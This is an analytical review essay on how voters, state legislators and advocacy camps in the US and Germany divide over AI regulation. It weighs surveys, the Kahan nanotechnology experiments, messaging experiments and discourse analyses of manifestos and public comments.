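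If the public broadly agrees on safety while organised camps fight over it, the camps do not simply represent two halves of a divided public. Their members may have more consistent worldviews than other people, or jobs and funding that depend on the outcome. They may also be arguing about matters most people have never considered, such as pre-emption or the publication of model weights. A survey in which people prefer safety to innovation is compatible with all three explanations.

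Public agreement also puts little pressure on politicians if voters care more about other issues. The political scientist Kyle Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, cites Pew Research Center polling in which AI ranked well below inflation, immigration, healthcare, abortion and crime as a priority. A politician who ignores what most voters want on AI therefore risks few votes, which gives donors, companies and campaign groups more influence. The published estimates imply that Americans would choose national rules written by companies to promote innovation in only about 40 percent of comparisons, yet the researchers consider those rules the closest to current US policy.

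### German voters

Agreement was even broader in Germany, where 90 percent of 1,506 people surveyed by telephone in June 2023 said there should be legal requirements for AI. Using this survey, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, estimate that support was 94.4 percent among people who intended to vote for the left, 87.6 percent among those who intended to vote for the right, and 83.9 percent among everyone else, including non-voters. The difference between left and right is small, but opponents were more than twice as common on the right (12.4 percent against 5.6 percent). A campaign against AI rules could therefore recruit more people from the right than from the left, even though large majorities of both support such rules.

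Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers help to predict which others, with a probability for each combination of answers. They used a computer to infer most of the links from the data, but ruled out some directions of influence beforehand. These included any influence of a person's opinion of AI on their vote, so the network can't show whether that happens.

The best predictor of support for legal requirements was people's opinion of the European Union's planned AI rules. Support was 93.4 percent among those who found the rules not strict enough and 72.9 percent among those who found them too strict. The study reports that this opinion explains 32.9 percent of the variance in support and that voting intention explains 13.4 percent. Both figures look too high, because applying the study's own formula to its published probabilities gives about 4.5 percent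 for opinion of the EU rules and at most 3 percent for voting intention. Opinion of the rules is still the stronger predictor, but neither would help much in predicting whether a particular German supports legal requirements for AI.

Thinking the EU rules are too strict is close to opposing regulation, so that opinion predicts whether people support regulation but does little to explain why. Only about 23 percent of people had heard of the rules, and many of the rest were probably giving a first impression.

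Fear of losing control of AI is more informative. About 70 percent of people at least somewhat agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. Among those who strongly agreed, 48 percent thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Voting intention explained practically none of this fear. If worldviews shaped what people expect from AI, left-wing and right-wing voters would probably differ at least a little, so this result favours the explanation based on expectations. It isn't conclusive, because voting intention is a crude proxy for worldview and the method tends to leave out weak links.

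The researchers built one network for people who saw AI as a risk and another for those who saw it as an opportunity, and included people who answered "both" in each. Voting intention was directly linked to support for legal requirements only in the risk network, where 95.4 percent of people on the left and 87.2 percent on the right supported them. Perhaps people apply their politics to AI only once they think there is a problem to solve, although a weak link is also easier to miss in a smaller sample.

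### State legislators before ChatGPT

Politicians have to decide on particular laws, so they might be more divided than voters. In late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*) invited 7,355 American state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Both parties were keen to act. Overall, 65 percent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96 percent supported managing it carefully. The table shows where the parties agreed and disagreed.

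| Opinion | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would support privacy legislation | 70 | 61 |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight or self-regulation | 67 | 38 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28 | 31 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30 | 18 |
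| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |

The legislators agreed there was a problem but disagreed about how far government should go to solve it. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of building the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. When asked whom to listen to on AI policy, they ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

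The sample is big enough to establish the large differences between the parties, but too small to show that they agree on other issues. It contained about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a party gap would generally have to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant. A real gap of 10 points over privacy could easily have gone undetected. The legislators who answered a survey about AI are also likely to be more interested in it than the 98 percent who did not.

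Politicians' views may not match those of their own voters. Jacobson and colleagues mention separate research in which Democratic members of the public were, surprisingly, more willing to support police use of AI for purposes such as predicting crime, even though they trusted the police less. Democratic legislators, by contrast, were far more wary of police use than Republican ones. If both findings hold, neither party nor a shared worldview can by itself explain what Democrats think about police use of AI.

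### Four triggers of party conflict

Jacobson and colleagues studied four episodes in which states passed AI regulation between 2019 and 2022, looking at how legislators behaved as well as what they said. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field they attach the issue to.

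Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial shows that it matters how a problem is defined. Its Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that such software was free of racial bias. Opponents denied that the bias existed, or said the existing bail system was worse. The sponsor dropped that requirement and argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software worked, and the bill passed unanimously.

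The policy tool affected Republican support in Illinois. In 2019 both parties backed a law that made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small bloc of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it had no enforcement provisions. The amendment also brought race into the debate, so it changed both the policy tool and how the problem was defined.

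In Colorado, insurers and business groups opposed a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and law enforcement won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported it, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues think academics can help keep an issue bipartisan. But the second bill also faced weaker lobbying and was about government rather than private business, and two bills are too few to separate these influences.

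The facial recognition bill also illustrates the fourth trigger. Republicans and Democrats have long-established positions on policing, and the bill's supporters moved it onto less partisan ground by including schools. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", attaching a new issue to whichever policy field offers the best chance of success.

Stable worldviews can't explain on their own why the same Republicans opposed one Colorado bill and supported another a year later. They might still explain why certain issues trigger division. Legislators in these cases split over racial equality and the size of government, which are also the subjects of Kahan's hierarchy and individualism questions. But the parties have long disagreed about both issues, so party could explain the split too.

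Material interest accounts for part of the Idaho result. Companies that insure bail lose business when courts release people without it, and release software could have made such releases more common. The head of their trade association helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. Republican legislators could therefore side with an established industry by voting for regulation.

Early agreement may also have been shallower than the votes suggest. Jacobson and colleagues suspect a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans accepted them to prevent stronger ones. That would be a fragile incompletely theorized agreement, since the two sides wanted opposite things to happen next.

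None of the four episodes concerned frontier models, and all ended before ChatGPT was released. The researchers looked only at bills that passed, so they missed any proposals that party conflict killed. Still, their account suggests why bills about catastrophic risk have attracted sponsors from both parties. Neither party has a traditional position on losing control of a machine, and publishing a safety plan is a fairly soft requirement. A licence would be a much harder one, and pre-emption ties AI to an old argument about federal power.

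### Following leaders or following ideology

Party differences in public opinion on AI governance seem to have grown. According to Jacobson and colleagues, a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found Democrats more supportive of developing AI, but party was not significantly related to how important people thought it was to govern AI. They also cite a 2025 review that describes widening party divisions over AI governance.

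Saunders takes both ideas from an older argument about race and American parties. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that party leaders took opposing positions on race after 1964 and voters followed them. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz argued in 1998 that voters' existing beliefs mattered at least as much. As the parties' ideologies became clearer, liberals moved to the Democrats and conservatives to the Republicans because those parties now matched their views.

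The first account implies that voters will adopt whatever position on AI their party's leaders settle on. If a Republican president went from opposing AI rules to supporting them, most Republican voters should do the same. The second account implies that voters would keep their views about technology and regulation and, over time, favour the party that shared them. Saunders expects the second, which is much closer to the worldview explanation.

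His expectation seems inconsistent with the low priority that voters give to AI. People rarely change party, and they are unlikely to do so over an issue they rank below inflation and healthcare. They can change their opinion of AI much more easily, so if party and AI opinion become aligned within a few years, it will probably be mostly because voters adopted their leaders' views. The ideological sorting that Saunders describes took decades and involved many issues at once.

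Leaders within each party currently disagree about AI. Saunders puts Warren and Sanders on the anti-AI side of the Democratic elite and Governor Gavin Newsom of California on the pro-AI side. Among Republicans, he sets Hawley and Bannon against Vance and Sacks. He cautions that voters may not share this division, which is among politicians, donors and policy experts. The labels are rough, since Newsom signed SB 53, the California law on frontier developers. While a party's leaders disagree, its voters can't rely on party loyalty alone to decide, so which leader they side with may reveal something about their worldview.

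### Separating party from worldview

If egalitarians are mostly Democrats and individualists mostly Republicans, a survey contains few people who could show which of the two matters. The statistical cost depends on r, the correlation between party and worldview. To estimate the separate effect of worldview as precisely as if the two were unrelated, a researcher needs about

1/(1 − r²)

times as many respondents. For r = 0.6 that is 1.6 times as many, which a national survey can afford, but for r = 0.9 it is 5.3 times.

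Even with a bigger sample, the survey wouldn't show whether people chose their party because of their worldview or took their worldview from their party. Suppose party and worldview have a correlation of 0.6, and a regression containing both gives an effect on support for AI licences of 0.3 for party and 0.1 for worldview (in standard deviations). Party's effect is three times as large in the regression, but if people chose their party because of their worldview, as in Saunders's account, worldview also affects support through party, and its total effect is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.28. If people instead took their worldview from their party, the total effect of party is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, and worldview contributes only 0.1.

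Measurement error biases the comparison in favour of party. Most people can say which party they support, so party is measured with less error than worldview. When a regression includes two related variables, the coefficient of the better-measured one tends to include some of the other's effect.

Repeated interviews would help most if some took place before party leaders agreed on a position. Studying people whose worldview and party conflict, such as egalitarian Republicans, would also help, though they may be unusual in other ways. A more direct method is to tell randomly chosen people where their party stands and see whether their opinion of the policy changes.

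## Experiments on information and stories

Experiments can test whether a message changes people's opinions. Researchers randomly choose who is told where their party stands, or they vary the facts people read, the story they hear or the person who delivers it. Because people are assigned to messages at random, if the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, the message must have caused the difference. Researchers can't assign worldviews at random, so at best an experiment can show that people with different worldviews respond differently to the same message.

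### Nanotechnology in 2006

The closest precedent involving an unfamiliar technology is an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Kahan and four colleagues ran it in December 2006 and published it in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). Also in December 2006, Berkeley, California, became the first American government to regulate nanotechnology, although its officials had begun by asking what a nanoparticle was. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues suspected that the city acted so fast because an unusually large share of its residents held egalitarian and communitarian views.

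The sample was about 1,850 Americans from an online panel, weighted to match the population. Roughly 1,500 read only a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. The other 350 also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and better treatments for disease, and one on its risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

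Most people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but 89 percent of those who read only the description still gave an opinion. The extra information did not change the average opinion, because it moved people with different worldviews in opposite directions.

| Group | Description only | With balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchists | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
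| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

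Before reading the information, people with different worldviews hardly disagreed about nanotechnology. More hierarchical people even felt slightly worse about it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This may help explain why egalitarians liked AI in the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. If AI resembles nanotechnology, a survey taken while people know little about AI will understate how much worldview divides them later, and may even be wrong about which group will view AI more favorably.

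Individualism seems to have mattered more than hierarchy. The information changed the gap between individualists and communitarians by 0.27 points and the gap between hierarchists and egalitarians by 0.17. Among communitarians, hierarchists and egalitarians moved by the same amount. The objection that the individualism scale is circular is weaker here, because people were asked about risks and benefits rather than regulation.

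### Why self-selection can't explain the result

Opinion polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, which suggested that the public would like it more as knowledge spread. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) report the same pattern among people who read only a description of nanotechnology. Of those already familiar with it, 81 percent expected its benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest.

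However, the people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried than others about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography. Learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced those other worries. These people were more often men, well educated and individualistic, and these traits probably led them both to read about nanotechnology and to think well of it. Kahan's explanation, in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), was that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies before others do.

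This kind of self-selection can't explain the divergence in the experiment, because participants were randomly assigned to read the two paragraphs or not. The individualists who read them were therefore similar, on average, to the individualists who didn't, including in education and prior knowledge. The same was true of the communitarians. Everyone who got the extra information read the same text, so if the two groups of readers moved apart, either they interpreted it differently or the result was due to chance.

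Surveys about AI face the same self-selection problem. Palm and colleagues found that concern about AI is related to experience with chatbots, but this could mean either that using a chatbot changes people's minds or that worried people avoid chatbots.

### How strong the evidence is

Random assignment doesn't establish that worldview itself was the reason people read the text differently. Liberals and conservatives also moved apart, as did white and Black Americans, and ideology and race are both related to worldview. The shift between Republicans and Democrats, 0.12 points, was not statistically significant, but it was not much smaller than the 0.17 for hierarchy. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that worldview mattered but party did not.

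The statistical tests were also lenient. They were one-tailed, so they counted only shifts in the predicted direction, and the change between hierarchists and egalitarians was significant only at the 10 percent level. An ordinary two-tailed test would have doubled the p-value, and the result would not have been significant even at that level.

A small sample of informed people was part of the problem. Suppose a researcher divides N people equally into four groups, for two worldviews with and without information. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of d standard deviations in the gap between the worldviews, with a two-tailed test at the 5 percent level, the researcher needs about

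N = 125/d²

people. A change of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 3,100 people, four times as many as it takes to detect an overall effect of the same size. With only 350 people in the informed group, the nanotechnology experiment was about as precise as one with 1,135 people divided equally. It could reliably detect only changes of about a third of a standard deviation, and the changes it found were probably at or below that limit. When a study this imprecise finds a significant effect, the estimate is often too large.

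### Trusted experts and appealing uses

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two further experiments. One tested whether it matters who makes an argument. When people read arguments without knowing who made them, they sided with the arguments that suited their worldview. When the researchers attributed the same arguments to fictional experts, people tended to follow the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever side that expert took. When experts with values like theirs appeared on both sides, the opinions of people with opposing worldviews moved closer together.

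This might help explain why the public is less divided over AI than the organised camps are. Leaders within each party disagree about AI, so voters can hear both warnings and praise from their own side. The experiment implies that if each party's leaders settled on a single position, the parties' supporters would move apart.

Party loyalty could also explain this result, though, because an expert's apparent values are a clue to which party the expert supports. To separate the two explanations, researchers could attribute a warning about frontier AI to a speaker whose party and worldview conflict, such as a Democrat who opposes most regulation. If egalitarian Democrats rejected the warning, that would suggest they cared more about the speaker's values than the speaker's party.

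The other experiment tested whether people's views of the technology depend on which use they have in mind. Everyone read the same balanced information, but with different uses emphasised. Emphasising consumer goods made individualists see more benefit, and egalitarians and communitarians see more risk. Emphasising pollution monitoring did the opposite. The experiment also included a use meant to please everyone, selling devices that clean up the environment, but it did not bring the groups together.

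People who read that nanotechnology could protect them from arsenic in groundwater or biological weapons became more worried about nanotechnology. Kahan and his colleagues think people transferred their fear of the poison or weapon to the proposed remedy. If people react to frontier AI in the same way, a developer that advertises its models as a defence against engineered viruses could increase public support for restricting them.

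These results make worldview a less useful predictor of a person's opinion, because one would also need to know which use of AI that person has heard about most. An individualist who hears about AI in shops may welcome the technology, but may grow suspicious on hearing that tax inspectors use it. Kahan and Rejeski cautioned that laboratory studies with fictional experts don't translate directly into communication strategies, and called for field experiments with real scientists and data.

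### Later tests of cultural cognition

Kahan's best-known later claim is that people who are good with numbers use their skill to defend what their group believes. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, he and his colleagues gave people a table of results that was easy to misread. Such a table might show that 200 of 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 80 of 100 who did not. More users than non-users recovered, but users recovered at a lower rate (67 percent against 80).

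In a study by Kahan and colleagues, numerate people did much better than others at interpreting figures about a treatment for a rash. When the same figures were about a gun ban, people's answers became less accurate and split along political lines, and being good with numbers did not reduce the split. Kahan thought numerate people checked the arithmetic more carefully when the obvious answer went against their side. If he was right, training and intelligence would make worldview matter more, which would be one reason AI specialists disagree much more fiercely than voters do.

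This claim has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, did not find the effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists three other studies that failed to find it, as did a 2023 study that took account of complaints about earlier replications. Kahan's side has challenged some of these failures. A 2017 guest post on the website of his Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether one experiment was close enough to the original to count as a replication. That experiment was presented as refuting the effect, but it was mainly a test of a way to reduce bias.

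One replication suggests that part of the claim may hold. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 western Europeans a similar task about immigration, using Kahan's two worldview dimensions. People's worldviews biased how they read the figures, but the bias was no greater among those who were good with numbers. On this evidence, worldviews can influence how people interpret data outside the United States and on another subject, but there is no reason to expect a stronger influence among experts.

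Researchers also dispute whether information divides people at all. Climate researchers had found that telling people how many scientists agree that humans are warming the planet changes their estimate of that agreement, which in turn changes their own beliefs. Cultural cognition implies that such messages will polarise people, since those who dislike the conclusion will dismiss the scientists. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, conclude that there is little or no evidence of this. They cite six years of data from one US state, where awareness of the scientific consensus and belief in human-caused warming rose together, and liberals and conservatives came to disagree less about whether a consensus existed.

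A trend in one state could have many causes, but the criticism still matters because it comes with experimental evidence on a subject that already divides Americans. It is harder to apply to frontier AI because campaigners have no comparable consensus to announce. Hinton and Bengio fear a catastrophe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be a normal technology. People who want to doubt a warning about AI can easily find a qualified scientist who gives them a reason to.

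Kahan's theory also predicted more conflict than there has been. He and his colleagues thought nanotechnology might become divisive, as nuclear power had. He and several co-authors later acknowledged in *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (2016) that feelings and cultural cognition could not together explain why the public fights over some risks and not others. They proposed that the fights arise from "culturally antagonistic memes", messages that tie a risk to a conflict between groups. If so, people's worldviews may have little effect on their opinions of AI rules until somebody connects the rules to an existing quarrel, as the Illinois amendment did by requiring employers to report applicants' race.

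### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. The emails, described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, contained either a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. The researchers registered their plan before they began, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

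Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, found that emails with expert information increased offices' engagement by 28 percent over the background email, and emails with stories increased it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the background email, 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the story. Stories worked about as well as expert information, even on a technical subject.

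The emails also presented AI as either an ethical or an economic issue. One might expect egalitarians to care more about who gets hurt and individualists to care more about competitiveness. Recipients engaged equally with both versions, and Schiff and Schiff add in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that this was true regardless of party. This is weak evidence against the idea that a message has to match the recipient's values, because party is a rough proxy for worldview and AI was not yet much of a partisan issue in 2021.

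More professional legislatures, which tend to have more staff and longer sessions, engaged more with both stories and expert information. So did legislatures in states with less previous experience of AI. The researchers did not assign these characteristics at random, but the results suggest that capacity and need for information, which have little to do with worldview, affect who pays attention.

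Engagement shows that a message got an office's attention. It doesn't show what the legislator thought of it, or even that the legislator saw it, since staff handle much of an office's email. An aide who opposes AI regulation might read a story about a biased algorithm to prepare a rebuttal. A 34 percent increase in engagement could therefore occur without any change in votes. Attention can still help a campaign group, because legislators rarely sponsor a bill on a subject they have never considered.

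An experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring positions. Zelizer (2018) points out in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* that theories of lobbying assume information affects which proposals legislators support, but there had been little direct evidence of it. He explains his method in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare the positions legislators took in roughly 300 cases where they had been briefed on a bill and 900 where they had not.

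Zelizer's design would suit an AI bill. A researcher could brief some legislators on a licensing proposal, record who later sponsored or voted for it, and use an earlier questionnaire to see whether individualists and egalitarians responded differently to the briefing. One legislature would have too few members to detect a difference between worldviews, so the researcher would have to repeat the experiment in many states.

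### Do stories of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of AI's present harms often say that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. If they are right, they have a practical reason to see safety advocates as rivals, whatever either camp believes about hierarchy or markets. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They described AI's risks to participants in different ways and then measured participants' concerns.

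Participants were more concerned about present harms than about a catastrophe, and their concern about present harms stayed high even after they read dramatic warnings. The large sample makes this finding more convincing. If each experiment had 3,600 people in four equal groups, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about 0.09 standard deviations, so the experiments would probably have detected any distraction from present harms much larger than that.

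The experiments measured concern, and people can worry about several problems at once more easily than institutions can deal with them. A legislature can hold only so many hearings, and newspapers and foundations also have to choose what to cover or fund. Talk of extinction could therefore take time and money away from present harms, even if individuals remain as worried about those harms as before. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

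The finding is encouraging for the alliance of safetyists and skeptics that Tran hopes for, because a campaign that warns of both dangers need not weaken either message. It also implies that the two camps are hostile to each other for some reason other than competition for the public's concern. They may be competing for money and influence, or they may dislike each other's view of technology.

Hoes and Gilardi's main result is an average over all their participants, and Schiff and Schiff compared legislators by party, so neither shows whether hierarchists, egalitarians and individualists respond differently to the same message about AI. The nanotechnology experiments did measure worldviews, but applying their results to a licence for frontier models relies on an analogy. That analogy has also weakened over time. Four in five of Kahan's participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology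 before he gave them two paragraphs to read, whereas many Americans have now used a chatbot and heard politicians argue about AI.

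## What the camps say: stories and alliances found in texts

The camps write their own manifestos, testimony and submissions, whereas researchers write the messages used in most experiments. The camps' texts show which arguments they use and which organisations take the same side. They are weaker evidence of what anyone privately believes, because a company's lawyers may word a submission to suit a regulator, and a campaigner may talk about jobs because a senator cares about them. Two organisations may also use the same phrase because they share an outlook, have the same funder or read the same newspaper, and the wording alone doesn't show which of these is the reason.

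### Three manifestos

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compare one text from each of three camps on four dimensions. They look for "sociotechnical imaginaries", which are shared visions of a desirable society that science and technology could help bring about. A 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, represents people who fear extinction. Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" represents accelerationists, and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, represents critics of present harms.

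| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control development | Abundance through growth, perhaps reaching other stars | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may refuse harmful systems |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and all of humanity loses if a superintelligent system has the wrong goals | Entrepreneurs and engineers drive progress, and markets reward merit | Mutual care, shared authorship and paid participation replace rule by experts and markets |
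| Science and technology | AI takes over research and escapes human control | Technology can solve any material problem | Technology is political, and community needs should direct it |
| Who can change course | Governments acting together, and soon | Builders and investors, if regulators leave them alone | Grassroots movements |

Oldenburg and Papyshev don't use cultural theory, so matching their three groups with its four worldviews is an inference from their findings. Andreessen is the easiest to place. He calls markets "an inherently individualistic way to achieve superior collective outcomes" and expects more technology to repair whatever technology damages, much as individualists expect nature to recover from any disturbance. DAIR sounds egalitarian, since it rejects hierarchy and wants the people it studies to help design and publish the research. But its main concern is injustice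 that already exists, while the egalitarians of cultural theory fear that a small disturbance could ruin a fragile world.

MIRI's statement mixes worldviews, as its camp does. It combines an egalitarian fear of one final mistake with a hierarchist remedy, an internationally controlled "off switch" that Oldenburg and Papyshev associate with technocratic, centralised governance. Because the mixture appears in a single organisation's statement, differences in worldview between the camp's members can't fully explain it.

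No text represents cultural theory's fatalist, who sees no point in any remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe all three texts as deterministic and MIRI's as "fatalistic", but they mean that each author presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. Their finding of determinism is also less striking than it sounds, because they set out to study how the three groups present AI's future as inevitable. They counted warnings of the form "disaster will follow unless we act" as deterministic, a standard that would also cover an engineer's warning that a dam needs repair.

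Some of the contrast may come from the kinds of text compared. DAIR's document is about how to conduct research, so it discusses paying participants, while Andreessen's is a general defence of economic growth. A DAIR submission on a licensing bill might have more in common with MIRI's position than its research document does.

### Choosing the most famous voices

A famous manifesto is probably more extreme and more consistent than the opinions of the people it represents. Suppose opinions on AI regulation follow the same normal distribution in two groups of 100 writers. On average, the strongest supporter of regulation in one group will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the strongest opponent in the other will be about 2.5 below it. A researcher who compared only those two people would find a gap of about 5 standard deviations, even though the two groups have the same distribution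 of opinions.

Researchers choose texts for their prominence, not their extremity, so the distortion is presumably smaller than if they picked the most extreme ones. But cautious manifestos seldom become famous. Writers also edit a manifesto until its parts agree, which few people do with their own opinions. Both tendencies make each camp's beliefs look more unified, and more opposed to those of other camps, than they are, which favours the worldview explanation.

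The problem also affects *Creating certainty where there is none*, in which Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat study AI as a political idea through the public statements of influential people. This approach makes sense if legislators read those people and not their followers. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose texts partly for their influence, and they call the result a snapshot. But they concede that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, so the influence of these texts on policy remains an assumption.

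### Mapping allies from their statements

In discourse network analysis, a researcher reads speeches, articles or submissions and records who supported or opposed each claim. Software then links organisations that took the same positions. The analysis can include hundreds of speakers, but three invented organisations and two claims are enough to show how it works.

| Organisation | Developers must submit to audits | Federal law should override state AI laws |
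|---|---|---|
| Safety non-profit | For | Against |
| Civil rights group | For | Against |
| Trade association | Against | For |

One simple score for each pair is the number of claims they agree on minus the number they disagree on. The non-profit and the civil rights group score 2 − 0 = 2, and each scores 0 − 2 = −2 with the trade association. On a diagram, the first two would form a cluster and the trade association would stand apart.

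The two allies may never have spoken, so their cluster is only a possible advocacy coalition. The result also depends on recording positions as well as topics. If the researcher recorded only that an organisation had mentioned audits or state laws, all three organisations would have identical links and the network would not show their conflict.

### Germany: several conversations

Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, applied discourse network analysis to Germany. They recorded topics but not positions, so their network can't reveal opposing coalitions. It does show that people who talked about AI were largely talking about different problems.

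The researchers coded 6,421 statements by hand. Of these, 3,762 came from a government consultation in 2018, 2,081 from debates in the federal parliament and 578 from randomly selected articles in two national newspapers. The debates and articles cover November 2017 to November 2019, a year on either side of Germany's national AI strategy. The researchers assigned each statement to a standard policy field, such as health, labour or civil rights, and removed repeated mentions of a field within one document so that speakers who repeated themselves didn't count for more.

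Members of every party connected AI with technology and commerce, but otherwise they mostly turned to subjects their parties already cared about. The Greens linked AI to the environment and transport, the far-right AfD to crime, and the Left Party to civil rights and welfare. The two governing parties emphasised education and commerce, as they had in their own strategy. This looks like ordinary party competition. Voters tend to trust particular parties on particular subjects, so a party benefits from linking a new issue to the subjects it is trusted on. A worldview might explain why Greens care about the environment, but it isn't needed to explain why they mention it when discussing AI.

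The ministries' topics were even more predictable. The health ministry talked about AI in health, the transport ministry about AI in transport, and the justice ministry mostly about civil rights. This fits Steve Rayner's view that people adopt the outlook of the institution they work in, but a simpler reading is that officials talk about their own departments' work.

In the consultation, firms, business associations and scientists concentrated on technology and commerce. Lemke and colleagues saw no strong opposition between business and citizen groups, who mostly "talk past one another". That finding is uncertain because the network leaves out positions, so two groups that fought bitterly over the same topic would look alike. The groups' different choices of topic are more solid evidence. In these years, Germans discussed AI in several separate conversations, not yet in a single dispute,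 and nobody was arguing about a licence for frontier models. The topics in parliament and the newspapers did become more alike after the strategy appeared.

### Ten thousand comments to the White House

Public consultations also include people researchers would not think to pick. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and later published 10,068 of them. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and had a language model sort the full set. The model gave most comments two of six labels: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk.

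The study calls these labels "AI worldviews", but they aren't worldviews in the sense of cultural theory. Its instructions to the model define an accelerationist partly as someone who emphasises deregulation, so using the label to explain a company's opposition to regulation would be circular.

The labels still help describe who wanted what, and the industry was split. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed. IBM and Microsoft supported voluntary standards and careful documentation. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation, while Anthropic said developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Meta and IBM defended open models, but Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights.

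Much of this follows from how the companies make money. Venture capitalists invest in start-ups, which have small budgets for legal compliance, and IBM sells to large organisations that want to know a product is safe to use. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to explain this way, because both were selling access to closed frontier models. Their leaders' beliefs about how dangerous AI is may have mattered more, although that can't be confirmed from a submission.

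Industry and civil society divided most clearly over pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state AI laws. Google, Meta and the venture capitalists all wanted it. Civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, pointed to the work state legislatures were already doing on fairness. Carvão and colleagues think the large companies wanted certainty across the country, while the investors wanted low barriers for start-ups. If so, the allies made the same demand for different reasons, and a network of positions would have shown only the demand.

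The three-manifesto scheme also leaves out a group found in the comments. The model couldn't find a valid second label for 463 civil society comments, most of them deeply hostile to AI. The commenters' main complaint was that developers had taken copyrighted creative work without permission, which many called theft. They also feared for jobs and the environment. Writers and artists have a clear material interest in the copyright complaint, yet none of the observers' sketches of the AI camps lists them separately.

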